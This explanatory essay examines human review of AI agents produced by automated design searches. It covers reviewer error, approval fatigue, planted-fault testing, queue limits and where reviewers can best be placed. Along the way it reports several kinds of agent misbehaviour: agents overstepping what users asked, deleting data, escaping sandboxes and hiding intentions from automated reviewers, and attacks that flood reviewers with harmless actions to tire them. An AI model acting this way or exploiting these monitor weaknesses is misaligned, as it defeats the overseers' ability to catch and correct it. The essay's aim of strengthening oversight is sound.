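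An AI judge marked all the safeguards as intact. It also flagged 17 rewrites as weakening a check, but 13 of them had replaced the check with a stricter one. A person who knew the rule's purpose could have spotted the conflict by reading both instructions. *Masked Erosion* didn't test whether people would, and human reviewers also make mistakes.

People should read any accepted change to a safeguard, along with new instructions that affect the same actions. They should also look at candidates with a perfect safety score, especially if another measure has dropped. Changes to the fitness function, the limit or the list of things the search may edit need human approval because they alter what every later score means. A person also has to choose an agent from the Pareto front and read its code before it leaves the sandbox.

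A quarter of GEPA's proposals, 45 in all, rewrote the rules about login details. At that rate, the software company's 2,000 candidates a day would include about 500 such rewrites, about five times what its four reviewers can read. But GEPA accepted only 7 of the 45, or about 4% of all its proposals. If reviewers read only the rewrites that the search is about to accept, they would have about 77 a day, which would take 26 of their 32 working hours at 20 minutes each.

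## How reliable are the human reviewers?

Reading 77 rewrites a day protects the software company only if its reviewers notice the bad ones. An agent made by the company Lovable wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked. Nobody noticed the fault, and it went out in more than 170 apps, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). Many developers rely on people to catch such mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation.

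### Trusting work that looks finished

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in people overseeing a coding agent. Their 36 participants, who all knew some Python, each did six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that the automatic checks caught in two, and had a fault that the checks missed in the other two. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

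Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Many had run general checks that could not have exposed the fault. A company therefore learns little by asking its reviewers how sure they are.

Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the 39% is not a general detection rate. The experiment also had no human-written code for comparison, so some of the misses may reflect how hard it is to find bugs in any code.

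A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught a hidden fault 12 times out of 24 when it came straight after a visible one, but only 1 time out of 11 when there was one correct task in between. These numbers are small, though the gap remained after adjusting for task difficulty.

### Approval fatigue and the 97% figure

People who answer many requests for permission tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble between agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action.

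*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and reviewers asked for changes half as often. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenth. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

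The agents may have been getting better, though. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality. Their figures would look much the same whether reviewers commented less because they found less to criticise or because they had stopped looking.

The best-known approval figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. These figures leave out actions that never produce a prompt, and 62% of users have at some point turned prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

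A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99%. A reviewer who refuses 3% of requests at random approves 97% but stops only 3% of the dangerous ones. A reviewer who stops every dangerous request and refuses 2% of the others as unhelpful also approves about 97%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent Codex approves around 99% of the requests it receives, yet refused 90.3% of test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

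Anthropic tested how carefully people review requests by planting a bad one in sessions with 1,053 paid testers. The testers used Claude Code in a practice environment without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one prompt to a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

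That is strong evidence that people click through prompts, but 13.6% is probably too low for engineers working on their own systems, because the testers had no code of their own to lose. The testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the quickest to click, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic, which sells the product that contains the automated check, published the result to explain why it was making that check the default.

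Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for whole tasks, a much higher rate than for single commands. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but the same people who readily approve single commands do object when they can see what the agent intends to do. That is a reason to ask for approval less often and about larger pieces of work.

### When faults are rare

People also miss things they seldom see. In a classic visual search experiment, cutting the share of images that contained the target from 50% to 1% raised misses from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that the share is often well below 1% in real screening jobs, such as checking baggage or looking for cancer. Boredom may be part of the cause. In a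 study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed the misses mainly to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

Adding reviewers may not help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them. Majority votes among seven students missed even more. If each person is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

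p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

At p = 0.489, this gives 0.484. Voting magnifies whatever most people do, including missing the fault.

If any single reviewer can stop an agent, a fault gets through only when every reviewer misses it. With the same miss rate and independent errors, that would happen 26% of the time with two reviewers and 13% of the time with three. Real reviewers tend to miss the same things, so the gain would be smaller, and each added reviewer would raise more false alarms. Still, a company that pays for a second reviewer should let that person stop the agent without the first reviewer's agreement.

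All of these people were looking at pictures. Reading an agent's code is slower and more varied, and the effect there may be larger or smaller. If it does carry over, improving the safety tests in an automated search would make reviewers less likely to notice the faults that still reach them, because they would see fewer faults overall.

### Planting faults on purpose

Airports deal with this partly by testing their screeners throughout the day. Software inserts a fake gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns at once whether it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes how screeners must retrain if their monthly score falls below a set standard.

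A company could do the same with agents. Suppose it hides 50 known faults among a month's reviews and its reviewers catch 30, or 60%. If they also caught 12 real faults that month, the best estimate is that there were 12 / 0.6 = 20 real faults and the reviewers missed eight. With only 50 planted faults, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 46% to 72%, so there could plausibly have been anywhere from 17 to 26 real faults. Allowing for chance variation in how many of them the reviewers caught would widen that range.

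If the planted faults are easier to spot than the ones agents actually produce, the company will overestimate its reviewers. Past incidents are a good source of faults to plant. According to an OpenAI customer story, the monitoring company Datadog rebuilt past code changes that had contributed to incidents and gave them to an AI reviewer. The same changes could be used to test people. The instruction to skip "extra" account checks, which an evolved agent gained in the experiments on deleted safeguards, would also make a good test because it looks ordinary.

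Planted faults must never reach a live system. Anthropic changed only the text that its testers saw, so approving the dangerous command did nothing. To test reviewers with a whole agent design, the company would need to record every planted fault and have a way to block release that doesn't depend on the reviewer.

The tests can also make reviewers better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. The students detected the real Ts more often, with hardly any false alarms, when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays with a planted T and told them afterwards where it was. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. Reviewers who keep seeing planted password leaks may get better at finding only password leaks, so the company should vary the faults.

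Cases with known answers can also be used to correct reviewers' judgments. Epping and colleagues ran a contest in which 290 people labelled cell images, 20% of which were cancerous. A third of the images had known answers. When nine people's yes-or-no answers decided each case, the group missed about 28% of the cancerous cells. Others gave a probability instead, and the researchers used the known cases to correct for people's tendency to guess too low. That cut the misses to about 9%, with false alarms of around 3%. Reviewers of agents could record probabilities too, but a company would need far more known cases than most have today.

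### Two jobs at once

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that human review fails more because of the demands of the job than because of the reviewers themselves. Someone using an agent has to supervise it while pursuing her own goal, such as getting a program to work. She would need to read the agent's reasoning, its plans, its choice of tools and its exchanges with other agents. This material is extensive and arrives quickly, and parts of it can change or disappear before she reads them. To approve one step properly, she has to understand the task as an expert would, remember what the agent has already done and foresee what the step will lead to.

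They also argue that the job of reviewing weakens the skills it requires. People who hand over their work get less practice at it, and those who start out with agents may never learn it. This argument is plausible but has less direct support. One study they cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that does not show that reviewers get worse at finding faults. One of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said their coding skills were "getting rusty".

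The main experiment suggests that reviewers would miss more faults if they lost skill. Beginners found 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the groups may have differed in other ways, but a reviewer who slipped from advanced to intermediate might start missing most hidden faults. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then to keep up their skills, and Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers to do some of their work without AI for the same reason.

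The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers may train agents on users' approvals, and a tired user's approval counts as much as an alert one's. Agents could then learn to write the confident, easy summaries that tired people accept, even if nobody intends it. The paper presents this as a risk, not as something that has been observed.

### Giving reasons before approving

One of the paper's remedies is to have reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. This is meant to stop the recommendation from anchoring their judgement, and it leaves a record for later audits. At high-stakes moments, the software could also prompt reviewers to state what assumption their approval rests on, or what evidence would change their mind.

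Mitchell and colleagues propose cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a problem before or while they receive help, but did not test it. They draw on earlier research, some of which suggests that it reduces overreliance on AI and that people dislike systems that use it. They also propose rest breaks, training, planted errors and changes to reviewers' incentives, and don't expect any one of these measures to be enough.

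Evidence on related measures is mixed. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a warning made non-experts less likely to adopt an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. But participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were also warned and still missed most hidden faults. In searches for rare targets, making people wait before answering did not eliminate misses. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

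What reviewers write probably matters more than whether they write something. If they are asked only to state their reasons, they could soon be writing "looks fine". Someone reviewing a refund can work out the right amount before looking at the agent's figure, but someone reviewing a new agent design has no answer of her own to compare it with. She could still list which files the change should touch and which test would fail if the change were unsafe, then run that test. That would at least address the most common weakness in the programming experiment, where people ran checks that could not have found the fault.

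### Someone to blame

A cynic would say that a reviewer's signature is useful to a company even if the reviewer misses faults, because it gives the company someone to blame. The scholar Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone", because the person nominally in charge of an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The Straits Times reports that Amazon has junior and mid-level engineers get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. If such a change causes an outage, the senior engineer is on record as having approved it, even if she had many others to approve that day.

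The objection is strong against review as many companies practise it but weaker against review in general, because people do find faults when they have time, information and the power to refuse. In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on the repair, so this doesn't prove that participants would have caught the faults they missed with five more minutes, but it does suggest that a one-minute review is unlikely to be thorough.

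Information and authority are easier to check. Reviewers can't make a real decision about whether to run a script if the prompt doesn't show them what is in it. Zhu and Cai (2026) note in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a takeover button doesn't prove effective control. A useful test of authority is whether reviewers ever stop anything important, and what happens to them afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approval, and that companies drop output targets that put careful reviewers at a disadvantage.

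A company that won't provide these conditions should not count a reviewer's signature as a safeguard. It would do better to limit what the agent can do and admit that nobody is checking its work.

### When the agent is better than its reviewer

Even a rested reviewer with plenty of time may not understand what a very capable agent has built. The obvious answer is to give the reviewer an AI too, since software doesn't get bored reading thousands of files. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of research papers. One thought the AI surpassed good human reviewers only in checking the code, and another praised an AI for searching the code thoroughly for inconsistencies.

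AI already catches dangerous single commands better than inattentive people do. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six of the 116 it let through, so using both would have blocked just 943. An inattentive person therefore adds very little to a good automated check. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116, so inattentive people and the check seem to miss much the same commands.

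Automated checks also have serious limits. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, an earlier version of Anthropic's check missed 17% (95% interval about 9% to 30%). Anthropic called the check arguably a step backwards for anyone who approves each action carefully, and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Testers at OpenAI found ways to mislead Codex's automated reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues add that the reviewer doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make its requests look harmless.

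Anthropic also found that its check did worse when it could read the agent's own messages and the output of its tools, so the check sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. The company says this is because the agent's account can bias the decision. Human reviewers may be just as easy to persuade, which is a reason to show them what an agent did before they read its explanation.

Reviewers may not catch more overreach when an AI screens out harmless actions first. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI assistant through a short simulation of a day's tasks. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed every action approved 40% of those seven. For another group, an AI handled eight harmless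 actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven that went too far. Participants in this group approved 46% of the seven.

Some of those approvals were reasonable, since few people mind an assistant phoning the airport to confirm a flight. But more than a third of the second group also let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. The AI had found every case, and the failure was in the human review. Letting people set rules in advance didn't fix this either, because they mostly chose "ask me" and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when asked.

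AI assistance should be most useful when it gives the reviewer something she can check herself. Participants in the programming experiment readily recognised a fault once a test had failed, but often missed faults that produced no such signal. An AI reviewer that suspects a hidden fault could write a short test that makes the program fail. If the test shows a blocked user logging in, for example, a person can see that something is wrong without understanding all the code that allowed it. This won't work for a danger that nobody can demonstrate safely, or for a fault that neither the person nor the AI suspects. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent may well miss the same faults as the agent.

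Some questions are easier for the user to answer, however capable the agent is. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its check had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a project may not understand every command it runs, but she knows whether she meant it to delete her colleagues' work.

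## How much speed does human review cost, and where should it be placed?

The software company from the earlier examples has four people to review the 2,000 candidate agents its search produces each day. If a review takes 30 minutes instead of the 20 assumed so far, each person can review 16 candidates in an eight-hour day, so the four can review 64, or 3.2% of the total. Reviewing them all would take 125 people. With four, the company has to slow the search down or leave most candidates unreviewed.

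### What a random sample catches

Suppose 50 of the day's candidates are unsafe, and the reviewers read a random 64. When they read an unsafe one, they notice the fault 70% of the time, which is generous given the 39% in the programming experiment. Each unsafe candidate then has a 0.032 × 0.7 = 0.0224 chance of getting caught, and the chance that the team catches none of the 50 is

(1 − 0.0224)^50 ≈ 0.32.

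So on about one day in three the reviewers find nothing, and on an average day they find one. The result depends on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Chance of catching none |
|---|---|
| No change | 32% |
| Reviewers notice every fault they read | 20% |
| Reviewers notice 39% | 53% |
| Eight reviewers instead of four | 10% |
| Five unsafe candidates a day instead of 50 | 89% |
| Ten minutes per review, noticing 40% | 14% |

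In the last row, hurried reviewers do better because they read three times as many candidates, which makes up for the faults they miss unless their detection rate falls below about 23%. This only holds when the aim is to find out whether the search has a problem. Someone deciding whether to release one particular agent should take the full half hour.

Random sampling reveals a common problem fairly quickly. If the search keeps producing 50 unsafe candidates a day, the chance that sampling finds none of them in three days is about 3%. With five a day, it takes 27 working days for that chance to fall below 5%. Either way, nearly all the unsafe candidates stay in the search.

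### Waiting for approval

The company could instead pause the search for human review after each generation. Suppose a generation has about 14 candidates and takes ten minutes to compute and 30 minutes to review, for a cycle of 40 minutes. Even if computing became instant, the cycle would still take 30 minutes, so the search would be only a third faster.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a share p of the work becomes N times faster and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is

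1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

Here p is a quarter, so the speed-up can't exceed 1/0.75, or 1.33. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to work that people share with AI agents, where adding agents doesn't speed up the part that needs human thought.

Halving the review time would make the search 1.6 times as fast, and dropping review would make it four times as fast. Dropping review becomes more tempting as computers get faster. If a generation took one minute to compute, dropping review would make the search 31 times as fast.

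Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, expect this pressure to push AI companies to give agents more of the reviewing. They cite Anthropic's figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing all of that wait would make the sessions five times as fast, though people surely spend some of it away from their desks or deciding what to ask for next. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

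Review also limits the search to working hours. In an eight-hour day, the company can complete 12 generations at 40 minutes each, while a search that never waits for review completes 144 in 24 hours. With enough computers, the company could still produce 2,000 candidates a day by putting 167 in each generation. But 12 large generations may not get as far as 144 small ones, because each generation builds on the last.

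The search loses less time if it continues during the review and the company discards the later work when reviewers object. If they reject one generation in 20, waiting adds 600 minutes for every 20 generations, while continuing wastes about 30 minutes of computing. During working hours, four reviewers could keep up with a new generation every ten minutes, because on average only three would be busy. Overnight, however, the search would get 96 generations ahead of them. The company also needs a way to roll back the search, and the sandbox has to contain it until the review is finished.

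### Why a busy reviewer is a slow one

A reviewer who is busy 99% of the time looks efficient, but candidates then wait a very long time. In a simple queue with one reviewer, where candidates arrive at random and review times vary a good deal, the average wait is

load / (1 − load) × average review time.

Load is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. At 90% load the average wait is nine review times, and at 99% it is 99. A reviewer with almost no spare time needs days to catch up after one busy morning. Sharing a single queue among four reviewers helps a lot, as these waits for half-hour reviews show:

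| Load | One reviewer | Four reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 80% | 2 hours | 22 minutes |
| 90% | 4.5 hours | 1 hour |
| 99% | 49.5 hours | 12 hours |

These are working hours, so 49.5 hours is more than six working days. If the search continues during a 4.5-hour wait, it produces 27 more generations before anyone opens the candidate.

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula, which multiplies the wait by (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. If every review took exactly 30 minutes, c would be zero and the waits for one reviewer would halve. But a few long reviews can delay all the others. If nine reviews in ten took 15 minutes and the tenth took 165, the average would still be 30 minutes, but the wait at 90% load would rise from 4.5 hours to 7.3.

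Their model also predicts that reviewers under pressure will check less. Time spent on one item delays everything behind it, so it becomes rational to let more low-risk and medium-risk work through unread. According to *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), when work arrives much faster than people can verify it, they still approve it but no longer base their approval on understanding.

Above 100% load, the queue keeps growing. If the search sends the four reviewers 80 candidates a day, the backlog grows by 16 a day and reaches a full week's work after 20 working days. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling agents, concludes that a company can't choose its review trigger separately from its number of reviewers.

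### When a threshold beats a random sample

A capability threshold helps if unsafe candidates are more common above it than below it. When the team can't read every candidate over the threshold, its advantage over random sampling is

share of unsafe candidates over the threshold / share of all candidates over the threshold.

If 60% of the unsafe candidates and 10% of all candidates are over it, the team catches six times as many as it would at random. The table keeps the 70% detection rate and the 64 reviews a day, with invented figures for how many unsafe candidates cross the threshold as the search improves:

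| Candidates over the threshold | Unsafe candidates among them | Unsafe candidates caught in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (3%) | 20 | 14 |
| 200 (10%) | 30 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 (50%) | 45 | 2.0 |
| 1,900 (95%) | 49 | 1.2 |
| Random sample of all 2,000 | 50 | 1.1 |

The threshold is excellent at 3% but hardly better than selecting at random at 95%. As the search improves, the figure will tend to rise from 3% toward 95% unless somebody changes the threshold.

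Compulsory review also slows the search. With 200 candidates a day over the threshold and 64 reviews a day, the search can run at about a third of its full speed. With 1,900 candidates, it can run at about 3%, which amounts to requiring approval for every candidate. Raising the threshold would clear the queue, but a long queue is not evidence that the danger begins at a higher level. A better rule would compare each candidate with its last approved ancestor and require a new review when the candidate's score had risen by a set amount or it had gained a new kind of tool.

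A capability threshold can catch fewer unsafe candidates than a random sample of the same size. If most unsafe candidates are less capable, a threshold that 10% of all candidates exceed might catch only 8% of the unsafe ones. It might still be right to review the capable candidates, because a single capable, unsafe agent could do more harm than all the less capable ones together. The formula should therefore use shares of expected harm, but these are much harder to estimate.

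### Six places to put the reviewers

The next table compares six designs, again assuming 50 unsafe candidates in 2,000, half-hour reviews and a 70% detection rate. In approval by generation, reviewers read four of the 14 candidates in each generation, and the search may build only on those they approve. In review by risk, an automatic check ranks the candidates, and the 64 it ranks riskiest include 25 of the unsafe ones. The table uses the threshold that 3% of candidates pass.

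| Design | Working days per 2,000 candidates | Unsafe candidates that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every candidate | 31 | 15 |
| Approve each generation | 12 | About 4 |
| Random audit | 1 | About 49 |
| Review by risk | 1 | About 32 |
| Review above a capability threshold | 1 | 36 |
| Search in isolation, review before release | 1, plus the final review | All 50 stay in the sandbox; none leaves unread |

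Approving each generation lets fewer unsafe candidates through than approving every candidate, but only because the search discards the ten candidates in each generation that nobody reads. Some of the discarded candidates might have been useful ancestors.

Review by risk and review above a threshold look similar in the table, but they differ on days with unusually many risky cases. Ranking by risk always gives reviewers 64 cases, so on those days a case has to be riskier to get reviewed. With a threshold, the standard stays the same and the workload grows. A fixed standard is preferable for a safety rule, as long as the company is willing to slow the search when the workload exceeds what its reviewers can handle.

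Some evidence beyond invented examples supports sending only selected cases to human reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study in which this improved detection by about 15% over blanket oversight, at the same 1% false alarm rate. But a 1% rate can still be too high. If a monitor checked all 80,000 actions that the company's candidates take in a day, it would raise about 800 false alarms. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 27 of the reviewers' 32 hours.

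*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates human review of 125 coding-agent actions to test whether people should review everything. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, after which each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of all actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

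The model assumes that people tire, which makes its result almost inevitable, and nobody has fitted its fatigue curve to real reviewers. The 64% also wouldn't transfer to the software company, because two-thirds of Turan's actions needed a person's attention, compared with one in 40 of the company's candidates. His simulation of an attack is more useful. In it, an attacker hid one malicious action among harmless ones to tire the reviewer. When the guard passed 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When the guard passed on 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100.

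Letting the search run in isolation is the most attractive of the six, since review doesn't slow the search. If the company releases one agent a week, its reviewers have 160 hours to examine it. They couldn't read the agent's whole history, which might include a thousand changes, but they could run tests and read the final code closely. If the agent the search selects is no more likely than the others to be unsafe, the chance of releasing an unsafe agent after a single ordinary review would be 2.5% × 30%, or 0.75%. That assumption is optimistic, because the search may have rewarded a hidden fault.

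The design also depends on the sandbox containing the agents. OpenAI's models escaped theirs, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident report on three events in October 2026 in which agents in an outside alignment evaluation tried to exploit Epoch's website.

A capability threshold is most useful for isolation. If a candidate scores well on tests of whether it can break out of its sandbox, the search should stop until people have examined both the candidate and the sandbox.

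*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes three ways for a review to start: at a point the developer fixed in advance, at an agent's request, or when the program coordinating the agents detects something unusual. An automated search needs fixed review points for releasing an agent and for changing the scoring, and its control program can watch for sudden jumps. It shouldn't rely on candidate agents to request review. In the paper's prototype, runs with 17 to 32 tool calls paused for between one and nine reviews on average. A script approved every review, so the test showed that the pauses work but didn't measure how long people would take or what they would notice.

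### Anthropic's agents in August 2026

Anthropic has published figures for a much larger system than the software company's. In August 2026, according to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect, usually within seconds. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second monitor, which read transcripts afterwards, produced the roughly 100,000 flags a week mentioned earlier, of which only the 50 or so highest-priority ones reached people.

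The second monitor flags one or two transcripts per thousand. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from this rate that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore read at most about one in a million.

No company could have people read everything at this scale. At half an hour each, the 100,000 flagged transcripts alone would occupy 1,250 full-time reviewers for a week. But 50 cases would take only 25 hours, less than one person's working week. Anthropic could review ten times as many with a team of about six, so the figure of 50 is partly a choice.

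The company tracks how much the monitors check (coverage), how quickly they check it (latency) and how often they raise a case (escalation rate), according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). None of these metrics measures what the monitors miss. A block rate of one in 47,000 could mean that agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor rarely catches them. If all 21,000 blocks were correct, the monitor missed about 2,400 bad actions at a 90% catch rate, or about 85,000 at a 20% catch rate.

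The figures also don't show how many of the 50 cases were real problems, or whether the automated steps missed a serious case among the other 99,950. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarising and human review steps. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has planted failures to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

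Reading unflagged transcripts at random isn't a practical way to rule out rare but serious problems. By the rule of thumb from the section on testing, finding no serious problem in 300 transcripts would rule out a rate above 1%, but that could still leave 500,000 bad transcripts a week. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million transcripts. Planted faults, like the ones airports use, are much more practical.

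Speed also matters after a case reaches a person. Anthropic says its human reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript. Pistillo and colleagues describe an OpenAI incident in which the monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later. OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Pistillo and colleagues also calculate that an incident with 5,000 flags would take about two years to clear at 50 a week, though they accept that a company could work faster in an emergency.

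### Slowing the agents when the queue grows

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, proposes that an organisation limit each reviewer's workload to the most they can sustain in a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. If the workload exceeded a limit, the organisation would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

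They don't specify the limit, but the queue calculations suggest that it should leave a good deal of slack. If the software company kept its four reviewers at 80% load instead of 99%, they would read about 12 fewer candidates a day, and the average wait would fall from 12 hours to 22 minutes. The company could then slow the search whenever the oldest unread candidate had waited two hours, and pause it after four hours.

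A search is easy to pause because no customer is waiting for its next generation, but pausing an agent halfway through moving a customer's data could itself do damage. For single actions, *SARC* proposes refusing automatically if nobody can review the action while it can still be undone. That works well when an agent tries to delete a database, but badly when it tries to cut off an attacker who is already inside the network.

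A company could meet the limit on paper by raising its trigger or rushing its reviewers. Reid and colleagues therefore want organisations to track how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they overrule the agent and how many planted errors they catch. These measures should show if the queue has shortened because reviews have gone from 30 minutes to four. A faulty or hostile agent could also flood the queue and halt everyone else's work, so the company should be able to pause cases from one source without pausing the rest.

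Such a limit still works as the search grows, which is its main advantage. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) distinguishes safeguards that reduce reviewers' workload from those that change how fast it grows. If a search doubles its output every six months, doubling the number of reviewers solves the problem for six months. A limit that slows the search ties the search's growth to the number of available reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* also suggests putting a price on reviewers' time. Inside a company, each team could have a budget of review hours, which would give it a reason to send fewer candidates and document them better.

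### What the delay costs

Requiring a human to approve every candidate makes the search 31 times slower. If the search were for a better way to design drugs, a result that would have taken a month would take more than two and a half years. The delay would harm people who needed new drugs as surely as an unsafe agent harms its victims, but incident reports would not record that harm. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* lists new cures, economic growth and new technologies among the benefits that slowing AI could delay. A slower search would also delay safety improvements, including fixes for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

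Most of that delay would catch nothing unsafe, because 62 of the 64 candidates the team reads on an average day are harmless. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, random sampling costs about $2,900 for each unsafe candidate it catches, compared with about $180 for review by risk. Anthropic similarly opposes rules that require manual approval of every action, The Decoder reports, because they create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Much of the value of a long agent session is that nobody has to watch it. Anthropic reports that among the longest Claude Code sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

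The case for waiting is just as strong where a mistake is permanent. A company can release a good agent a week later, but it can't recover data an agent has leaked, and it may not be able to recall an agent that has copied itself elsewhere. The loss from a delay is also known, while the harm from an agent nobody understands could be almost any size.

A review just before release is much easier to justify than a review of every candidate. Suppose a new agent is worth $50,000 a day, so a two-day review costs $100,000. If there is a 2.5% chance that the agent is unsafe and a 70% chance that reviewers would notice, the review has a 1.75% chance of preventing an unsafe release. The delay is worth it if an unsafe agent would do more than about $5.7 million of harm. An agent that drafts marketing emails probably wouldn't do that much harm, but one that can delete customers' databases could do it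 in a minute.

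## Can a review requirement hold when competitors do not follow it?

A two-day review costs a company two days of income from its new agent. It can cost much more if a competitor skips its own review and takes the customers.

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each about to put a new agent to work. If both review their agents, or both skip the review, they split the market and earn $5 billion each. If only one skips, it gets there first and earns $7 billion, and the other earns $3 billion. Each skipped review also adds ten percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost each company $15 billion, so it costs each of them $1.5 billion on average. In billions of dollars, they can expect:

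| | B reviews | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviews** | A 5, B 5 | A 1.5, B 5.5 |
| **A skips** | A 5.5, B 1.5 | A 2, B 2 |

Each company earns half a billion dollars more by skipping review, whatever the other does. But if both skip it, each earns $2 billion instead of $5 billion, not counting the harm to everyone else. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in 2026, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped this way, because less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

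A penalty can change the result if, on average, it costs a company more than the half billion dollars it gains by skipping review. If regulators have a one in ten chance of discovering a skipped review, the fine must be above $5 billion. If the chance is nine in ten, about $560 million is enough. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not change either company's choice.

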